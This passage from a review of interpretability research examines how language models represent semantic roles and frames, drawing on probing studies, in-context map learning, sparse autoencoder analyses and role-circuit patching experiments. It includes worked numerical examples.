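| Persimmon 8B | 87% to 97% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77% to 91% |

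People judged the sentences the opposite way. The researchers analysed ratings from 117 participants, who scored the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical). Participants rated the passive sentence as closer to the original than the reversed one, and about as close as the variant with near-synonyms. They rated the reversed sentence no closer than the variant that changed the words, the grammar and the roles together. The type of variant explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings.

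Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' hidden states more than roles do. The first experiment does not quite establish this, because the reversed sentence keeps the original's words as well as its syntax, while the passive sentence adds two words. A model that ignored word order would give the reversed sentence a cosine similarity of 1 with the original. Word overlap clearly has some effect, since the reversed and passive sentences were both closer to the original than the near-synonym variant, which kept the grammar and the roles. Cosine similarity can also fail to reflect information that accounts for little of the variation in a vector, as Lampinen and colleagues showed with their easy and hard properties.

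### Twelve ways to hand over the milk

The second experiment tested smaller parts of the models for role information. It used sentences about giving, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". The 1,200 sentences formed 50 sets, each with 12 grammatical structures used once with the man as giver and once with the woman. With only active and passive sentences, a classifier could succeed by checking the order of the nouns and whether "by" occurs. The variety of structures was meant to rule out such shortcuts.

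Grammar again strongly affected the cosines, but roles had some effect too. When two sentences differed in one grammatical respect, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon produced more similar vectors if the sentences had the same giver. With two or three grammatical differences, this effect disappeared in Llama 2 and Persimmon and reversed in GPT-2. BERT showed no reliable effect in any of these cases. Participants rated sentences with the same giver as more similar in all three.

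The researchers then trained a linear classifier to decide whether two sentences had the same giver, using the difference between their vectors. They trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 ways of choosing the two. Guessing would score 50%, and most layers scored below 60%. Layer 5 of GPT-2 did best, and its average accuracy was between 59% and 67%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures were held back, so the classifier had probably learned something about particular structures that only sometimes coincided with roles. About 70% of human participants gave higher ratings to the pairs with the same giver, but this figure is only loosely comparable because they weren't asked to identify the giver.

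Attention gave better results. BERT has 144 attention heads, components that each set how much a token draws on every other token. A classifier using the attention weights of a single head in layer 11 judged with 79% accuracy whether two sentences had the same giver. Its accuracy was about the same however much the grammar of the two sentences differed. In that head, "gave" and "milk" attended more to the giver than to the receiver, and the receiver attended more to the giver than the giver did to the receiver. The researchers did not run this analysis on the other three models because it needs attention in both directions.

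It may seem strange that a head can track givers when the hidden states hardly do. But a head computes its attention from hidden states. Apart from a constant, the score that determines how much token i attends to token j is

score(i, j) = (Qhᵢ) · (Khⱼ)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two tokens' hidden states from the layer below, and Q and K are tables of weights that belong to the head. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. If the head attends to the giver in most structures, the hidden states of "gave", "man" and "woman" must together contain enough information to find the giver. The weak results for hidden states therefore concern the marker and the full stop, where the researchers took their vectors, and do not extend to every word in the sentence. No single word need have a ready-made label such as "giver", though. The hidden state of "man" might record that it follows "by",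 and that of "gave" that it is passive, and the head might combine the two clues.

Denning and colleagues chose the full stop because, in a left-to-right model, no earlier token can contain information from the whole sentence. But the model uses the full stop's hidden state mainly to predict how the next sentence begins, which seldom depends on who gave the milk. If a later word does depend on the giver, the model can still retrieve that information from earlier tokens. A prompt that ended "so the person who now has the milk is the" would make the role relevant at the token where the researchers take the vector. The experiments on role circuits use prompts closer to this.

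The four models date from 2018 to 2023, and the two larger ones did no better than GPT-2 on these tests. Much more capable models exist now, and their answers leave little doubt that they can work out who gave what to whom. But results from four older models cannot settle how strongly that information shapes a current model's summary of a sentence.

Roles also affect which words models predict next, though again not quite as they do in people. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) repeated three psycholinguistic experiments on language models. The models distinguished between verbs that were plausible and implausible given the roles of the preceding nouns, but none reproduced the more selective pattern found in people.

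### From a hidden state to human-rated properties

A cosine measures how far a hidden state has moved, but not what the movement means. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (Chronis, Mahowald and Erk, 2023) interprets the movement by translating hidden states into property norms, the lists of properties that people give for a concept. It uses three collections of norms. One lists properties such as "has bristles" for 541 concrete nouns, another covers more than 4,000 words of several kinds, and the third has ratings of 535 words on 65 general properties, such as colour, harm and the movement typical of living things.

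They collected up to 200 occurrences of each word from the British National Corpus and took the word's hidden state at layer 8 of BERT for each one. They grouped these states into five clusters, which roughly correspond to different uses of the word, and averaged each cluster. Then they fitted a mapping from the averages to the property norms. For the first two collections, a linear mapping worked best. It is like a linear probe, but it gives a value for each property instead of a probability for each label. The fitted mapping can also predict a word's properties in a particular sentence from its hidden state there. "Ring" in a sentence about boxing should get different values from "ring" in one about a wedding, although the norms contain only one list for the word.

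No property norms existed for words in context, so Chronis and colleagues tested the predictions on 20 words that the collection of concrete nouns lists separately for each meaning, such as "hose" for watering and "hose" for leggings. They left these words out when fitting the mapping and then predicted the properties of each meaning from sentences. The average precision was 0.50, where 1 would mean that the properties people listed always ranked above all others. The best earlier result for single words out of context was 0.36, although the two tests are not directly comparable.

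With this tool, they could study construal. English allows both "three beautiful days in London" and the odder "a beautiful three days in London". Linguists hold that the second presents the days as one continuous stretch. Similarly, we can say that a musician played "five boring songs" with a good one in between, but not "a boring five songs" with a good one in between, because the second phrase presents the five as a single block.

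The researchers compared the noun in the two phrasings across a sample of 1,000 sentences. In the odder phrasing, the five properties that rose most were "measure", "one", "green", "unit" and "grow". The five most typical of the ordinary phrasing were "animal", "leg", "child", "human" and "please". One pair showed a particularly clear effect:

| Sentence | "Measure" for "meals" | "Unit" for "meals" |
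|---|---|---|
| They consumed five ugly meals | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| They consumed an ugly five meals | 0.18 | 0.13 |

A meal is not normally a unit of measurement, so the higher values must come from the phrasing. "Measure" and "unit" fit the linguists' account very well, while "green" and "grow" have no obvious connection with it. "One" may reflect the construal of several days as one stretch. But only the odder phrasing has "a" or "an" before the noun phrase, and the article could raise "one" even if the model represents the days in the same way. Putting an article elsewhere in the ordinary sentence, as in "A family spent three beautiful days in London", would help to separate these explanations.

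A second comparison kept the words the same but swapped the subject and object. In one original sentence, a chambermaid stuck her head around the corner; in the swapped version, a head stuck her chambermaid around the corner. Across 486 such pairs, nouns gained properties linked with living things, such as bodily movement, when they moved from object to subject, and lost them when they moved the other way. People do something similar with invented words. Chronis and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kako in which readers of "The rom mecked the zarg" rated the rom as more animate than a grammatical object would be.

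The shift was only partial. A simple classifier using the predicted properties correctly identified whether a noun was the subject or the object in 80% of the natural sentences and 73% of the swapped ones. Another classifier using the same properties distinguished nouns in natural sentences from nouns in swapped ones with about 70% accuracy. The hidden state of "head" therefore reflects both its usual role and its current one. The balance probably depends on the layer. Chronis and colleagues describe earlier work which found that BERT's lower layers represent "chef" as the subject of "The onion chopped the chef", and only the higher layers represent it as the object.

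This is evidence that context changes a noun in a meaningful direction, but it does not separate the subject from the agent, because the same noun is both in an active sentence with "stuck" or "chopped". Chronis and colleagues also point out that some of the effects may come from the mapping and not from BERT.

### Crossing roles with grammar

Fillmore's commercial transaction offers a way to separate them, and with it a test of whether "buy" and "sell" share a frame but differ in profile. Four sentences are enough to tell the effect of a role from that of a grammatical position:

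| Sentence | Carla's role | Carla's position |
|---|---|---|
| Carla bought the computer from Sally | Buyer | subject |
| Sally bought the computer from Carla | Seller | after "from" |
| Carla sold the computer to Sally | Seller | subject |
| Sally sold the computer to Carla | Buyer | after "to" |

A researcher would measure some property of Carla in each row, such as how strongly a probe identifies her as the new owner or how agentive she appears in a mapping to property norms. The effect of role is the average of rows one and four minus the average of rows two and three. The effect of position is the average of rows one and three minus the average of rows two and four.

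Suppose the new-owner probe gives Carla scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, from top to bottom. The effect of role is then 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the effect of position is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A shared frame predicts the first effect. The second is consistent with a difference in profile, but is weak evidence alone, because Chronis and colleagues found that nouns become more agentive as subjects in many kinds of sentences. It would support profile specifically only if it depended on the verb. Since "pay" profiles the Seller and "buy" does not, Sally should be more prominent in a sentence with "paid" than in one with "bought".

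In a left-to-right model, the researcher would have to take these measurements at a later token that refers back to Carla.

### Familiar words on an unfamiliar map

The comparisons so far use ordinary English, in which a model can rely on what it learned about each word in training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave familiar words relations that exist only in the prompt. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a random walk on the grid, moving to a neighbouring square at each step, and recorded the word on each square visited. Llama 3.1 8B received only this long list of words and had to predict the next one.

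The model eventually gave most of its probability to words next to the current one on the grid. The researchers also averaged each word's recent hidden states and plotted the averages with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. After enough steps, the plot of a late layer looked like the grid. When the words were arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest. In layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, matching their places on the ring.

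To measure the change, the researchers used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

The sum runs over all pairs of words, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the map and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar hidden states. The energy fell as the list grew, and it reached its minimum shortly before prediction accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues inferred that the model first learns the structure of the map and then uses it to predict.

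Words with strong existing relations, such as the days of the week, behaved differently. The days already form a ring in the model's hidden states. When the researchers put them on a new ring in a scrambled order, the two directions with the most variation still showed the normal week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With a long enough list, the model's predictions still followed the new order. Context seems to have added a second structure without removing the stored one. Encyclopaedic meaning requires something similar, since a reader who learns that a café opens only on alternate days does not forget the order of the week.

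### Neighbours that rub off on each other

Arditi's reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit lets a model repeat earlier sequences. If "bird" followed "apple" before, the model predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. The circuit has two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each token into the hidden state of the next one, and induction heads use that information to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In a walk on a grid, any word that once followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so repetition always gives a valid answer.

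Arditi tested this by setting the output of selected heads to zero. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads and normally reached an accuracy of about 0.90:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

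The third row fits poorly with Park and colleagues' interpretation, because the grid remains even when the predictions fail. The grid is evidently not enough for accurate prediction and may be a by-product.

Mixing could produce it, because previous-token heads add something from the preceding word to each word's hidden state, and the preceding word is always a neighbour on the map. Suppose "apple", "bird", "car" and "egg" form a ring in that order, and their vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other. Every pair has a cosine of 0, and the Dirichlet energy is 16. Now add to each vector the average of its two neighbours' vectors. Neighbours on the ring then have a cosine of 0.67, words on opposite sides have a cosine of 0.33, and the energy falls to 8. The ring is now visible in the vectors, although the only change was to mix in each word's neighbours. Arditi did the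 same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a single round of mixing recovered the grid.

Individual hidden states in Llama fit this explanation. When "math" directly follows "plane", its hidden state tends to lie between the averages for the two words. Park and colleagues had rejected copying as an explanation for the accuracy because accuracy did not rise as it would if the model copied perfectly after seeing a word once or twice. This result does not rule out copying that needs more examples or is imperfect.

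Mixing does not fully explain the grid. Arditi acknowledges that previous-token heads work from the start of the list, but the grid appears only after many words. He also acknowledges that real heads transform the information they copy instead of just adding it.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether models use the maps they encode. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori and colleagues, 2026) showed models a random walk followed by examples of a rule that links one position on the map to another. According to Arditi's summary, the models encoded the layout but had difficulty using it for such spatial tasks. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) mixed walks on two competing maps in one prompt and found both maps in the hidden states, in separate sets of directions. Patching late layers almost fully transferred a preference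 for one map from one prompt to another. Adding the difference between the two maps' hidden states also moved predictions the intended way, while control vectors of the same size did not.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies and infers structure. Finding two maps is weaker evidence than they suggest, since words that mix with neighbours from both maps could carry traces of both. Patching late layers may partly transfer the answer itself. The experiment with added differences is harder to explain by mixing alone, because it shows that the model's predictions respond to the information about the maps.

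### Does a basketball float more beside a lake?

The same problem affects any test of Barsalou's prediction that a fitting context makes it easier to retrieve the fact that a basketball floats. A researcher could take the hidden state of "basketball" from a sentence about a lake and from one about a gym, map each to property norms, and compare the values for "floats". But "lake" is itself associated with floating, since boats and ducks float on lakes too. If attention merely adds a little of "lake" to "basketball", a linear mapping will add a little of whatever "lake" contributes to "floats". The value would rise even if the model had no information about what basketballs do in water.

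Selection of stored knowledge would depend on the noun, whereas simple mixing would affect any noun in the same place. A brick can therefore serve as a control:

selection = (basketball by lake − basketball in gym) − (brick by lake − brick in gym)

Suppose the value of "floats" for the basketball rises from 0.20 in the gym to 0.50 by the lake. This supports Barsalou only to the extent that the brick's value rises less. If the brick's value rises from 0.02 to 0.28, selection accounts for only 0.30 − 0.26 = 0.04, and the lake accounts for the rest. If the brick's value stays at 0.02, the whole rise of 0.30 depends on the noun. In a left-to-right model, the lake has to come before the noun, as in "Beside the lake lay a basketball".

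Chronis and colleagues' results for five uses of "fire" come close to such a test. "Hot" had a high value in four of the uses, including destructive fires and cooking fires. The exception was artillery fire, where "weapon", "kill" and "loud" stood out. So some properties appear across contexts and others only in a particular one, much as in Barsalou's experiment. But gunfire is a different sense of the word, whereas a basketball in a lake is still an ordinary basketball. "Weapon" could also have come from mixing with words beside "fire", such as "machine-gun".

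Their swapped sentences control better for neighbouring words, because "chambermaid" and "head" appear with the same words in both orders. The swap changes how animate each noun appears, which depends more on the noun's grammatical position than on any stored fact about chambermaids. A test of stored facts would need both the brick example and Barsalou's skunk example. The skunk's value for "smells" should be about as high in a sentence about a library as in one about a bad odour. If it varies as much as the basketball's value for "floats", the model lacks the stable core that Barsalou found in people.

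## Sparse features, and whether a list of features makes a frame

Chronis and colleagues could interpret hidden states only with lists of properties that people had already written down. A sparse autoencoder, which doesn't need such lists, is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few directions, called sparse features. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for, which gives them an inventory of what the hidden states at one layer contain. But Barsalou argued in 1992 that a list of properties, however long, is not a frame, and the same argument may apply to a list of sparse features.

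### Writing one hidden state as three features

Language models seem to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in their hidden states. They can do this if the directions for different concepts overlap a little, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does little harm because only a few concepts matter in any one text, but because of it, researchers can learn very little from a single number in a hidden state.

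Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the standard design. In its simplest version, it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The encoder turns the hidden state h into a list of activations f, one for each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds the results to give ĥ, a reconstruction of h. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the total activation. The second term keeps most activations at zero.

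Suppose each of a model's hidden states has four numbers, and the hidden state for "chips" in "They fried the chips" is (2, 1, 0.5, 0.1). An autoencoder has learned five features. For simplicity, its encoder and decoder use the same directions, and the decoder's offset is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Direction times h | Encoder offset | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
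| potatoes | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| frying | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| electronics | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.68 | −0.7 | 0 |
| music | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

The electronics feature scores 0.68 only because its direction overlaps with the potatoes direction, and its offset cancels the score. The decoder adds up the other three features, 2 × food + 1 × potatoes + 0.5 × frying, and gets (2, 1, 0.5, 0). The squared error is 0.01. If λ is 0.1, the penalty on activation is 0.35, so the loss is 0.36. Training adjusts the directions and offsets to lower the average loss over very many hidden states.

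Real autoencoders are much larger. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, used 32,768 features for Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers. About 50 features were active at a time. Another common design, the top-k autoencoder, keeps only the k largest activations instead of penalizing activation.

### From food to hash browns

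To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly, and often have another language model write a label. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts that this feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and activated most strongly only for that bridge.

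More recent work finds features for everyday things at several levels of detail. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained top-k autoencoders on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Their largest autoencoder had 131,072 features. They checked which features were active on the same texts and found 114,762 pairs in which one feature appeared to be more general than the other. One chain runs from "Food" to "Potatoes" to "Hash browns / rosti", and another from "Music" to "Jazz" to "John Coltrane".

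Larger autoencoders can also separate the senses of a word. One feature in an autoencoder with 4,096 features responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and a question about Autobots, the robots of the Transformers franchise. The largest autoencoder had separate features for the franchise and the electrical device. We would expect this separation for a word that evokes several frames, but also for a word that appears in texts on several topics.

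Features with similar directions form neighbourhoods. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, cites an example from Anthropic's map of Claude's features, where the feature for Helen Keller is close to the one for Jane Goodall. Both were famous women, but closeness alone doesn't show what two neighbours have in common. Topical association would produce many of the same neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood can also be ordered. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a cluster of GPT-2 features reconstructed the days of the week as a ring. The order of the days appears in how those features combine, and a list of their labels would omit it.

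Some neighbourhoods of features may arise only because the autoencoder is small. In one of Peng and colleagues' smaller autoencoders, the features for the prefixes "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained part of the direction for the prefix "a", which brought them closer together. Peng and colleagues predict that such clusters will disappear in larger autoencoders, but they present this part of their theory as a sketch.

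### Labradors and blue squares

More generally, the features may depend as much on the autoencoder as on the model. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger autoencoder had three features in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text within base64. This is called feature splitting. In a related problem, called absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some cases it should cover. For instance, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because "short" has its own feature.

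Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. They first compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2. In an autoencoder with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in one with 768. Adding unmatched features to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information. They then trained another autoencoder on the feature directions of a larger one, to see whether the features had parts. The feature for Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

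They explain such compound features by the pressure to keep few features active. To describe coloured shapes, a small autoencoder might learn three colours and three shapes, and use two features for a blue square. A larger one has room for a feature for each of the nine combinations, so it needs only one at a time. In the chips example, a single "fried potatoes" feature pointing along (2, 1, 0.5, 0) would need an activation of only 2.29 instead of a total of 3.5, which lowers the loss from 0.36 to 0.24.

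In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that this pressure also works against hierarchies. If a "labrador" feature is active only when a "dog" feature is, the pair cannot be part of an optimal solution unless their directions coincide. Training replaces them with features that are never active together, such as one for labradors and one for other dogs. With an unlimited number of features, an optimal solution can have one for every data point. The absence of a "dog" feature therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the general concept. The proof covers an idealised autoencoder with a penalty on total activation, and real designs differ.

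Peng and colleagues dispute the more pessimistic conclusions. They assume that a model has a fixed set of basic features and prove, under certain conditions, that larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common. The tests mostly support this. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had a close match at all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for a standard method without sparsity. General features also returned after splitting. The feature for the prefix "a" matched its target less well as the autoencoders grew, then better again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active features as the largest.

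That last result helps to reconcile the two sides. In the chips example, merging the three features helps an autoencoder that may keep only two active, but not one that may keep any three active. The loss also affects splitting in other ways. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output as well as its hidden states had directions that were more distinct from one another, which suggests less splitting.

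The two sides also agree that small autoencoders are incomplete, since Peng and colleagues' theory predicts this. They disagree about whether the features have parts. The evidence from Einstein is incomplete because the parts that Leask and colleagues found explained only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, and what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may lie in the unexplained 45%. Peng and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because it comes from embedding models, which summarise whole texts. The hidden states for single words in a model that predicts text may behave differently.

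For frame theory, losing a general feature when a specific one appears is a more serious problem than features having parts, because FrameNet's frames inherit from more general ones. A researcher who finds a feature for obeying rules but none for satisfying requirements in general cannot tell whether the model lacks the general feature or the autoencoder failed to find it. Features having parts matters less because neither Langacker's theory nor Barsalou's needs a single correct level of detail. For Langacker, the concept of a knuckle presupposes that of a hand, which presupposes that of an arm, and Barsalou's values can have values of their own.

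### What a list leaves out

Barsalou argued against the lists of independent properties that psychologists used to describe concepts. Such a list for a car might include "petrol", "red", "manual" and "driver". It doesn't show that petrol is an alternative to diesel but not to red. It also omits relations, such as the driver's control over the engine's speed, and constraints between values. An autoencoder also describes a hidden state as a list of features, with a number for each.

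The autoencoder for coloured shapes has features for red, green and blue, but nothing in its list groups them as values of the attribute colour. A hierarchy of features could supply the grouping, since Barsalou's values are more specific kinds of their attributes. In one proof, Peng and colleagues assume families in which exactly one of two specific features is active whenever the general one is, much as a car runs on either petrol or diesel. Their results from real texts don't show that the hierarchies have this form. "Potatoes" is below "Food", for example, but a meal can contain both potatoes and onions, so one specific food doesn't rule out another. A hierarchy that links petrol to fuel also doesn't make fuel an attribute of cars.

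**Relations.** Unlike cosine similarity, co-activation, which means that two features are active on the same texts, can have a direction. Suppose "Potatoes" is active on 1,000 texts and "Food" on 40,000, with 950 texts in common. "Food" is then active on 95% of the "Potatoes" texts, while "Potatoes" is active on only about 2% of the "Food" texts. This asymmetry could help to recover the direction of inheritance between frames, but it does not identify the kind of relation. Jazz is a kind of music, whereas John Coltrane was a musician who played jazz, and the chain from "Music" to "John Coltrane" does not distinguish these two links. Co-activation between "driver" and "speed" would also not show that one controls the other.

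The model may instead store the relations in the networks that adjust each hidden state after attention. Beckmann and Queloz describe how the weights of such a network could connect an active "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to others such as "in San Francisco" and "designed by Joseph Strauss". They call the simplest version of this account an idealisation, but cite experiments suggesting that models retrieve facts mainly in these networks. A list of the features at one layer would omit these connections. In their example, though, a weight sets only the strength of a connection. The kind of relation is part of the feature's label, "designed by Joseph Strauss", so recording who designed other bridges would take many more features.

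In Barsalou's frames, a constraint makes one value depend on another, as when flying shortens a journey. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that dates could have a similar effect in models. The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, so a feature for the year 1900 could suppress the usual link from the bridge to San Francisco. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this, but they cite evidence that models use one feature to suppress another, which is the kind of mechanism a constraint would need.

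### Which box holds the coffee

Even a complete list of features can leave out which property belongs to which thing. "A blue square and a red circle" and "a red square and a blue circle" involve the same four features, so the sum of their directions is the same for both. A larger autoencoder could have a feature for blue squares, but this only works for familiar combinations, not for new ones introduced in a prompt, such as Box Z containing coffee.

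Feng and Steinhardt proposed a solution in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). Suppose a prompt puts coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M. On their account, the model adds one abstract mark to the hidden states for "Box Z" and "coffee", and a different one to those for "Box M" and "stone". The marks don't depend on what the boxes contain. To answer a question about Box Z, the model finds the item with the matching mark. When they swapped the hidden states of two items, the model still paired each with its original partner, so the pairing did not depend on the items' positions in the prompt.

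*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) traces these marks to a small set of directions that mainly encode order, such as whether an item comes first or second in the prompt. Changing a hidden state along these directions changed which items the model paired.

Such a mark provides part of what a frame requires. If Carla buys a computer from Sally, and Omar buys a horse from Lena, marks for "first" and "second" could keep the two sales apart. They would not distinguish the Buyer from the Seller within each sale, or distinguish containing coffee from selling it. The model would need other information for that, perhaps from the verb.

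Sparse autoencoders may also be poor at revealing these marks. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), Makelov, Lange and Nanda studied how GPT-2 completes a sentence about giving with the right person's name. One property, which of two names came first, had only two values, but their autoencoders divided it among ten or more features, each active on a small group of sentences with no clear meaning in common. Similar features reappeared when they changed the training data, so chance in training does not fully explain the result. Makelov and colleagues add that the most economical list may not include a feature that separates the two orders. Someone reading such a list could easily conclude that the model ignores order, even though it needs this kind of information to tell two sales apart.

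### Are word meanings made of features?

Grindrod asks more broadly whether the same evidence from language models suggests that word meanings are made of parts. In earlier work with others, Grindrod has defended the holist view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. On this view, a model captures these relations as closeness, with "king" near "queen" and "prince". Two models represent a word alike to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if their hidden states have different dimensions.

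Sparse autoencoders suggest an alternative, the feature composition view, on which "king" consists of features such as masculine, royal and leader. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", context would remove ferocious and large from "lion" and add cuddly and soft. This resembles the componential analysis of "bachelor", except that features can be present to varying degrees.

Autoencoders can rebuild hidden states from features, but Grindrod argues by analogy that this doesn't prove the view right. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical. We could rebuild the words from a shared stock of columns, but no column would be part of a word's meaning. Grindrod accepts that features have an advantage over the columns, because people can often interpret them.

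Grindrod therefore looks at actual features. When a small model processes "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, only four features contribute noticeably. One responds to forms of "grow" and reaches 45% of its maximum. The others respond to first-person words (15%), the ending "-ing" (12%) and verbs involving the body (8%). The first accounts for most of the meaning, but it hardly breaks "grow" down into anything simpler. A random sample from Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, includes features for salt, roofs, air conditioning and video compression, none of which looks like a building block for other meanings. Matryoshka autoencoders, a newer design that makes some features more general, do not yet provide clear evidence of such building blocks either.

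An older objection, which Jerry Fodor made after turning against definitions, also applies. If "red" means colour plus something else, we should be able to remove colour and keep the rest, but no meaning seems to remain. The problem is worse if features come in degrees, since it is unclear what a king with half the royalty would be.

Grindrod concludes that the feature composition view is not currently plausible, and that it is better to see features as meaningful units alongside words, with neighbours of their own. Holists can include features in their network as long as the features are countable. They would not be countable if every direction were a meaningful feature, because there is always another direction between any two. But Grindrod does not expect, for example, a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning.

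The samples support this conclusion, though Grindrod examines only one word in detail, in a model with a single layer. But frame theory never depended on meaning having basic parts. Understanding "alimony" requires knowledge of marriage and divorce, whether or not that knowledge can be broken down further. A feature for air conditioning represents the sort of specific knowledge that understanding a word draws on, according to the encyclopaedic view. The holist network is also not a frame by Barsalou's standard, because its only kind of link is similarity, which works the same in both directions. It could place "buyer" near "seller" without recording who pays whom.

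Beckmann and Queloz treat features more like concepts than like parts of meaning. A feature brings together the many ways of referring to one thing, and the model uses it to produce its output. Understanding a concept also requires links to other concepts, as "cat" is linked to "mammal" and "furriness". They call these links conceptual because the links are part of what it is to be a cat, and distinguish them from factual links, such as the link between a bridge and its location. This distinction resembles the dictionary view's line between definitions and knowledge of the world, although they leave open how sharp the line is.

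In their account, however, the same networks store both kinds of link in the same sort of weights. If that is correct, the mechanism does not separate definitions from facts, as the encyclopaedic view would predict. A defender of the dictionary view could still look for a difference in use, for instance by testing whether "cat" activates "mammal" in every context and "the bridge" activates "in San Francisco" only in some. But in Barsalou's example, a skunk's smell comes to mind in any context, which suggests that the results might not separate definitions from facts either.

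## Causal experiments on roles, spatial schemas and moral frames

To learn which features a model uses when it produces an answer, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the effect, because even a complete list of its features would not show this. Few have done so for frames. Their experiments cover participant roles, the spatial meanings of "in" and "on", and two moral frames from politics. In all three cases, simple associations between words could explain at least part of the results.

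### The courier, the office and the truck

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, looked for the circuits behind eight roles. A circuit is a small set of model components and connections that carries most of a given behaviour. Their prompts come in pairs:

- "The courier delivered the package to the", which should continue with "office"
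- "The courier delivered the package with the", which should continue with "truck"

The first prompt calls for a Goal and the second for an Instrument. Both have the same courier, verb, package and number of tokens, so the researchers could compare activations token by token. The other six roles were Source, Path, Location, Time, Beneficiary and Topic. They generated the sentences from templates and word lists, and kept a pair only if the model's most probable next word was the intended one in both prompts, which left about 6,000 to 8,000 pairs per model.

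They tested Llama 3.2 1B and three sizes of Pythia, with 14 million, 410 million and one billion parameters. Pythia's developers published copies of the models saved throughout training, so researchers can see when a circuit forms.

The next step was to find the connections that matter. The components are attention heads and feed-forward networks, which adjust each hidden state after attention. Patching every connection between them separately would take far too many runs, so the researchers estimated the effects instead, with a method called edge attribution patching:

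score(u → v) = (output of u in the second prompt − output of u in the first) · g

Here g is the gradient at component v, which measures how fast the loss rises as v's input changes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right word. The gradient at a single point can be close to zero even when a large change in the input would affect the loss, so they averaged the gradient over five points between the two prompts.

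Suppose the output of an attention head differs by (0.5, −0.2) between the prompts, and the gradient is (2, 1). The score is then 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Sending the second prompt's value along this connection would raise the loss by about 0.8, which more than halves the probability of "office". For each role, the researchers kept the 200 connections with the largest scores, positive or negative, and called them the role's circuit. They repeated this on copies of Pythia from different stages of training.

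### How small the circuits are

In the largest Pythia model, the 20 strongest components accounted for about 90% to 92% of the attribution for the four roles that Aljaafari and colleagues report in most detail. A component's attribution is the sum of the absolute scores of its connections. The study's overall figure is 89% to 92% within 28 components.

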